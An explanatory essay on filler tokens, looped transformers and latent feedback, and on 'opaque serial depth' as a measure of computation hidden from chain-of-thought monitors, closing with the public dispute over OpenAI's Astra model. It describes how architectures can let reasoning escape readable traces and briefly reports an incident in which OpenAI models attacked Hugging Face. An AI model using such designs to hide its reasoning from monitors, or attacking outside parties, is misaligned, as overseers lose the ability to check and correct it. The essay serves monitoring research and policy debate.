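Suppose a model with 80 layers receives a question followed by 1,000 dots. Each dot gets its own vector, which passes through all 80 layers. Attention can add information from the question and the earlier dots to this vector, and the KV cache keeps the results available to later positions. The model therefore has 1,000 extra positions where it can compute and store partial results.

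The dots add no serial depth, however. They are known in advance, so the model can process them all in parallel. Later positions can use a dot's results only in layers above the one that produced them, so the longest path through the computation is still 80 layers. This holds even when the model writes the dots itself, because the next pass receives the same dot as input at layer 1 whatever the previous pass computed.

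A transformer can use filler tokens such as dots to do work in parallel. If it adds 1,024 numbers in pairs, the dots can provide places for the 512 sums of the first round, the 256 of the next, and so on, but each round still needs its own layers. If every step needs the result of the one before, the dots don't help because no steps can be done in parallel.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) state in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer reading polynomially many filler tokens is still a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size. It therefore stays inside TC0, just as it does when it answers directly.

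Filler can still add power within that limit. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) studies filler, which it calls "pause tokens", in transformers whose vector length grows only as log n. The construction assigns one pause token to every gate of a circuit and one to every wire. One layer copies the gates' inputs to the wire tokens, and the next combines them at the gate tokens, so two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit. With polynomially many pause tokens and logarithmic precision, these transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0. Li and colleagues had reached the same class with polynomially long vectors, so extra positions can substitute for longer vectors.

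No one has proved that this requires pause tokens at logarithmic precision. London and Kanade do prove that pause tokens let transformers compute more functions when each number has a fixed number of bits and the weights may differ for each input length n. Without pause tokens, a circuit whose size is some fixed power of n can simulate such a transformer, and some functions in AC0 need larger circuits.

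Their experiment used parity. The accuracy of a two-layer transformer with a causal mask had fallen to chance by 100 bits, perhaps because only the final position can read the whole string. Removing the mask kept accuracy near perfect up to about 200 bits, and adding one pause token per bit did better still. At each pause token, the models learned to compute whether the string contains at least a given number of ones, as in the TC0 circuit for parity. But they needed those values as training labels, and no model learned from the final answer alone.

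### Small models that learned to use dots

Pfau and colleagues had run into the same training problem in a cleaner test of filler. Their main task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. For 15, 22 and 73, the tens digits sum to 10 and the units digits sum to 10, so the answer is yes. A solver can add up every pair and then check whether a third item cancels the sum. The pair sums do not depend on one another, so the model can compute one at each dot.

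A four-layer model with 34 million parameters trained on ten million examples, half with the pair sums written out and half with dots in their place. With 12 items, it scored 100% on the examples with dots. A model trained only to answer directly scored 66%, near chance on this data, despite five times as many passes over the training set. With six items, both models succeeded.

To check that the model used the dots to compute its answer, the team froze a trained model, gave it fewer dots and retrained only its last attention layer. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. That fits the pairing method, since 14 items have 91 pairs and 60% of the model's 184 dots is about 110.

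Whether the models could use the dots depended on their training data. A model trained on dots alone did no better than one that answered directly. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on written steps in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, the models failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs. Most reasoning in ordinary text is of this kind, so in 2024 there was little reason to expect language models to learn to use dots from ordinary text.

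### Filler in frontier models

Some models had learned to use filler tokens, though. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave models mathematics problems followed by either filler (the numbers from 1 to 100 or 300) or extra copies of the problem, and required them to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Problems | Direct | With filler | With the problem repeated |
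|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | easy competition problems | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | generated arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | generated arithmetic | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | generated arithmetic | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | generated arithmetic | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | generated arithmetic | 15.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

The differences in the bottom two rows are within noise. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the earliest to gain measurably. Placeholder Latin worked as well as counting for Opus 4.5, but very long filler often lowered scores. Repeating the problem may help partly because the causal mask prevents words from attending to later text, so the whole question is available to every word only in the second copy.

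These gains are much smaller than those from written steps. With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so filler closed about 6 points of the 45-point gap between direct answers and full reasoning.

Larger relative gains came on questions that chain facts together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt found that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions with two linked facts and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. With four, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong, though some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected. If the figures are right,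 filler can help even when the model must recall facts one after another, as long as it has enough layers to complete the chain.

Filler might help only by making a model respond more carefully, with no computation at the filler tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B and found that some work partly by shifting the model's mode of response, and that the gain depends on the combination of filler, prompt and task.

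*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) gives direct evidence that models compute at filler tokens. Its test questions were short chains of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" (164). Adding filler dots raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The paper then paired questions with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the KV cache at the dots from a source question to a target question. This moved the source question's answer from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model's answer changed 35% of the time, but it became the source question's answer only 6% of the time. When a transplant changed the answer, it therefore usually corrupted the calculation without replacing it, but the changes show that the answer depended on the cached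 content at the dots.

Brauer and colleagues also found that with dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Dots therefore widen a single pass, as the theory predicts, while written steps add passes that start from a finished result.

### Traces the model needs, and traces written afterwards

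A model may not need its trace at all, so any test of the trace's content should first check how the same model answers without one. The combinations of these two results have different implications for the idea that the trace works as memory.

| Direct answer | Answer with the trace blanked | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | the content did the work |
| wrong | right | extra positions were enough, which counts against memory in the text |
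| right | right | the model did not need the trace for this question |
| right | wrong | the blanking itself did harm |

Easy MMLU questions mostly belong in the third row. In these cases, finding that the answer was settled early does count against the memory account as an explanation of the traces. The text stored nothing that the answer depended on, and it will mislead a reader who takes it as a record of how the model reached the answer.

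It does not count against the claim that written steps let a model solve problems beyond a single pass, because that claim concerns problems the model cannot answer directly. A model that can already answer doesn't need to store intermediate results. Evidence against the claim would have to come from the second row, such as a model that used dots to follow chains far longer than its layers allow. Filler has moved some answers into that row, but only where the computation fits within the model's layers.

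An answer that becomes readable partway through a trace is also consistent with the early steps producing it. The reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested often spent the later part of a trace rechecking a solution they had already found. If the answer is readable only from that solution on, the early steps helped produce it and the later ones did not. The relevant question is whether the answer was available before the first step.

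A correct answer doesn't prove that the steps were valid, especially on yes-or-no questions. In *Boule or Baguette?*, some traces reached a correct verdict through invalid proofs. If a model answers correctly despite a mistake inserted into its trace, that doesn't show it ignored the trace, since it may have read the mistake and corrected it.

Which questions require written reasoning changes with each generation of models. Redwood Research found that, without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 (since replaced by newer models) could answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. It could also answer half of the questions on which o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, needs at least 1,500 tokens. So o3-mini might need a trace to reach an answer, while GPT-5.5 might write the same trace after its answer is already determined.

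## Recurrence without written words: looped layers and latent feedback

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute at but no more serial depth. Two other designs feed results back into the network without turning them into words. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Latent feedback passes the top layer's vector from one step to the bottom layer at the next.

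### How results get back to the bottom layer

Suppose the 80-layer model from the earlier examples runs its whole stack four times for each token. The output of layer 80 goes back into layer 1 at every position, and the same weights process it again. The longest path within one token grows from 80 layers to 320, or from about 6,000 sequential operations to about 24,000. With looping, 260 later layers can use a result from layer 60 of the first loop, compared with 20 without it.

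Looping can also save weights, since a 60-layer stack that runs twice is as deep as a 120-layer model. But four loops take four times the computation per token of a single pass, and they also need four times the KV cache in the usual design, where each loop keeps its own. A model that loops a fixed number of times and answers directly is still limited to TC0, because its depth is constant. To compute functions outside TC0, the number of loops has to grow with the input length.

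Coconut, a method from Meta, replaces written reasoning with latent feedback. At each reasoning step, it feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input, in place of a token's vector. In an 80-layer model, the longest path after 1,000 steps is 80,000 layers, the same as after 1,000 written tokens, but there is no text to read.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues writes a token at every step and also feeds the latent vector back into the model. They note that this lets more information pass between steps but adds no asymptotic depth.

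For a model with L layers, T reasoning steps and r loops per token, the designs compare as follows.

| | Written steps | Looped layers | Latent feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest path | T × L | r × L per token, or T × r × L if the model also writes T tokens | T × L |
| Longest path that avoids written tokens | L | r × L | T × L |
| Where results stay | text and KV cache | text and a separate KV cache for each loop | KV cache, and the text if the model also writes tokens |
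| Bits returned to the bottom layer | at most about 17 per step | up to 64,000 per position in each loop | up to 64,000 per step |
| What a reader can see | every step, though the text may leave out part of the computation | only what the model writes after its last loop | nothing in Coconut, and the tokens but not the vectors in a full-bandwidth transformer |
| Training | ordinary next-token training | parallel across the text, at r times the computation | one position after another, unless several parallel passes approximate it |

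### Loops and written steps at equal counts

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, count the steps each method needs for a calculation in which some results depend on others. A model that writes its steps needs about one token per result. Each loop can compute every result whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops only has to match the longest chain of dependent results. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes about 1,023 written steps or about ten loops.

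The looped network has to hold all the results of a round at once, so in Xu and Sato's construction its number of weights grows with the number of results. The network that writes its steps does not need to grow like this. Each loop also recomputes every position in the text, while a written step computes only one. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step still take a similar amount of time, because a written step spends most of its time loading the cache from memory, while a loop keeps the processors busy.

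The comparison becomes exact when the number of steps grows as a power of log n. The class TCᵏ contains the problems that polynomial-size majority circuits can solve with depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ, so TC⁰ is the case k = 0. With logarithmic precision and vectors that may grow polynomially, a transformer that loops (log n)ᵏ times can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while one that writes (log n)ᵏ tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹.

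The second bound reuses the argument that a circuit can check every possible short trace at once. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10. A trace of 100 tokens then splits into ten blocks of ten tokens, and a constant-depth circuit can handle each block. The whole trace needs depth proportional to 10, whereas 100 loops can use depth proportional to 100. This gap exists only if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ, which theorists believe but have not proved.

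For problems with one right answer, a looped transformer does at least as well as chain of thought when the number of loops equals the number of written steps. Earlier work that Xu and Sato cite shows that a looped transformer can carry out any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of loops. Written steps have an advantage when randomness helps, because the model usually samples each token and can use the result in later steps. In Xu and Sato's model, loops are deterministic, and randomness enters only when the model picks an output token.

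Xu and Sato prove that polynomially many written steps can solve some counting and sampling problems that polynomially many loops cannot, provided that some of these problems have an efficient randomised method and no efficient deterministic one. Their example is estimating how many settings of a formula's variables make it true, where the formula is true if all the conditions in at least one of several lists hold. A program can estimate this number by sampling settings at random in a suitable way. A model can write these samples into its trace, but a deterministic loop has no source of randomness.

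That assumption is shakier than the one behind the advantage of loops. Many complexity theorists expect that every efficient randomised algorithm can be replaced by an efficient deterministic one, in which case the separation disappears. The result also applies only to deterministic loops, and a designer could give loops random numbers or combine them with sampled tokens.

Xu and Sato also trained small models on four problems that parallel methods can speed up. For the models that write out their steps, they tried two ways of training them to use shorter traces and reported the better score for each length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

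| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of rearrangements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a path connects two nodes | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

With eight steps each, the looped model did better on every task than the model that wrote out its steps. Given 64 tokens, the model that wrote steps matched or overtook it on three of the four tasks. On arithmetic and connectivity, the number of loops needed to keep accuracy high grew only logarithmically with input length, as the theory predicts. When asked for random valid colourings of a graph, the looped model kept returning a small subset of them, while the model that wrote steps covered them more evenly.

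The experiments used looped transformers to represent unwritten reasoning because Xu and Sato found Coconut harder to train.

### Exchanging tokens for loops

Xu and Sato let the network grow with the input. In October 2026, Zhou and Lu gave a construction that keeps the number of weights and the bits per number fixed. It starts from Li and Wang's simulation of a Turing machine with several levels of queues, where each token carries out one step of the queue machine. The looped version carries out L steps per token, one in each loop, which cuts both the number of tokens and the window length by a factor of L.

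Their worked example has one queue of seven symbols and three loops. At every step, the machine reads the oldest symbol in the queue and adds a new one. Steps 9, 10 and 11 all happen within a single token, and in them the machine reads the symbols it added at steps 3, 4 and 5. Those symbols are cached two positions back, one in each loop's cache, so the model needs a window of three tokens instead of seven.

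The difficulty is that a loop can read only its own cache, so each symbol has to be in the cache of the loop that will need it. Zhou and Lu achieve this by choosing queue lengths that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by the number of loops, as 7 does when divided by 3.

Ignoring constant factors, simulating a million-cell machine with two levels of queues and no loops takes 1,000 tokens per machine step and a window of a million tokens. With 1,000 loops, it takes one token per step and a window of 1,000. The cache still holds a million entries, 1,000 for each loop, and the network still runs 1,000 times per machine step. Looping therefore shortens the visible text but leaves the total work and memory unchanged. The shorter window does not contradict the theorem that window length equals space, because that theorem applies to a fixed number of layers.

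The written trace also leaves out more of the computation. In the example with three loops, the tokens record the machine's state at steps 6, 9 and 12, but not the states in between. Zhou and Lu suspect that this would make the method hard to learn, because ordinary training corrects a model only on the tokens it predicts and gives no direct signal about the hidden steps. They ran no experiments. Their construction also assumes that the cache already holds the input in the right arrangement, and they do not show that reading a prompt would produce that arrangement.

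### Training the full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues did train a model with latent feedback, on a larger scale than earlier work of this kind. At each step, the model combines the top layer's last vector, h, with the vector e of the token it has just written:

u = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e).

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each part of the vector passes through. The result u goes into layer 1. This step adds less than 1% to the computation in a forward pass.

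Training is more difficult because the returned vectors, unlike the correct tokens, are not available in advance. The input at position 500 depends on the vector from position 499, which depends on the one from 498, and so on, so exact training would need 500 sequential passes.

Wang and colleagues approximate this with two or three passes, each of which processes all positions in parallel. The first is an ordinary pass over the whole document. For the second, they shift every top-layer vector one position to the right, combine it with the token there, and run the network again. A third pass does the same with the vectors from the second. After three passes, a vector has affected inputs up to two tokens later through the feedback channel.

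Because extra passes take more compute, three-quarters of the training used ordinary single passes, and the extra passes came late. A model whose remaining batches all used two passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. Replacing some of those batches with three-pass batches, 3% of the total, kept the model stable for 1,000 passes. Wang and colleagues do not know exactly why three passes are enough.

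They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and report that these match or approach ordinary transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. The extra passes multiplied training computation by 1.28 in one version and 1.5 in another, so most of the saving is in text rather than computation. The table gives scores for the version that used less computation, after further training to follow instructions. On the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

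| Test | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

Turning the feedback on raised scores by about three points on GSM8K and less than one on the programming tests, but lowered them by 0.6 points on MATH-500. Reading the prompt twice helped on all four benchmarks. The second reading adds depth because the vectors from the first reading go through the whole stack again before the model starts to answer.

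Before instruction training, the model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, which would be expected if the vectors carried some of the intermediate results. The effect was weaker after instruction training or with worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples, which came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, taught the model to write everything out again.

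Another of their measurements suggests that this model did little long reasoning in its vectors. They rebuilt the KV cache for four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, from the text in three parallel passes. The rebuilt cache was within about 1.2% of the original, and the most probable next token was the same 99.88% of the time. Three passes should have missed most of any long calculation that the model passed from vector to vector, with each step depending on the last.

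### Opaque serial depth

Written steps let people check a model's reasoning, and developers use automated monitors to check the trace for signs of misbehaviour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much a model could compute without leaving such a record. It is the serial depth of the longest stretch of computation between points people can read. An 80-layer model that writes out its steps has an opaque depth of 80 layers, however long the trace is. If the same model used Coconut, its opaque depth would grow by 80 layers with every latent step.

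Counting written tokens as readable, one can calculate the depth of a single forward pass for Google's open Gemma 3 models at the longest text each accepts. The depth is 4,490 operations for the model with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These are upper bounds, since nobody can search every possible circuit for the shallowest one. A published automatic calculator gives values about 28% higher but takes seconds, while a calculation by hand takes hours.

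Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing the draft text and a set of vectors from each revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if these intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

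Engels and colleagues then tested which figure is closer to the truth. They cut each vector down to the information in its few most probable tokens, and the model did as well as before on mathematics, science and programming tests. Most of the tokens with high enough probability were guesses at the final text at that position or nearby. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4's. They warn that this depends on the model's design, which pushes the vectors toward the meanings of ordinary tokens.

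Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, use a stricter rule that does not depend on such tests. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- the model learned to produce human-understandable output there during pre-training, its initial training on text and similar material;
- its possible outputs have not grown beyond that, for example to include vectors or newly invented symbols;
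- developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Training must also not adjust the output at that point as if it were a continuous vector. This rules out Coconut and the vectors of full-bandwidth transformers, and it means DiffusionGemma's vectors count as opaque whatever the tests show. A looped transformer's depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops.

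Their looser rule counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, which lowers the measured depth of Gemma 3's smallest model from 4,490 to 1,954. Depths are therefore comparable only when measured with the same rule.

A company can calculate the strict version before training a model, which is an advantage, but it means the measure doesn't reflect what training does to the text. A trace still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it illegible. The measure can also count trivial work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each layer repeats a routine many times that rescales 16 numbers at a time, which adds about 12,200 operations. The routine has no learned weights and could not hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this result a flaw in their definition.

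### The dispute over Astra

These questions became a public argument in September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that it appeals commercially because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

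Critics were worried about monitoring. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to reconstruct a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the filler-token tests on frontier models, said the news might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

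Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would adopt looping and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning at all.

OpenAI staff replied that the company had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. As evidence, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details of Astra's design later. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using looping, and that OpenAI gave no further detail when asked.

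The factor of two makes Astra very different from a model with full latent feedback, whose opaque depth grows with every token. If the loops shared one KV cache, unwritten results could return to earlier layers, and the depth would grow with the length of the text. Pachocki's figure therefore rules out a shared cache, if that figure covers paths that run from one token to the next.

But a factor of two is still large for ordinary transformers. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth doubles every three to four years at recent rates of growth. They add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

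More evidence came with the model's release in early September. Sheffield and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI's documentation, Astra's chain of thought is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. They consider greater depth a plausible contributor but say the cause is unclear. Models have so far used only a small part of their depth when answering directly, so changes in training could matter as much as extra layers. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour on 9 September and questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding the reasoning.

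Sheffield and colleagues want companies to publish the opaque depth of their models. They suggest that companies with secret architectures give it as a multiple of the opaque depth of a model with a public design, so that outsiders could calculate the actual figure. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4 does not allow this, because GPT-4's design is also secret.
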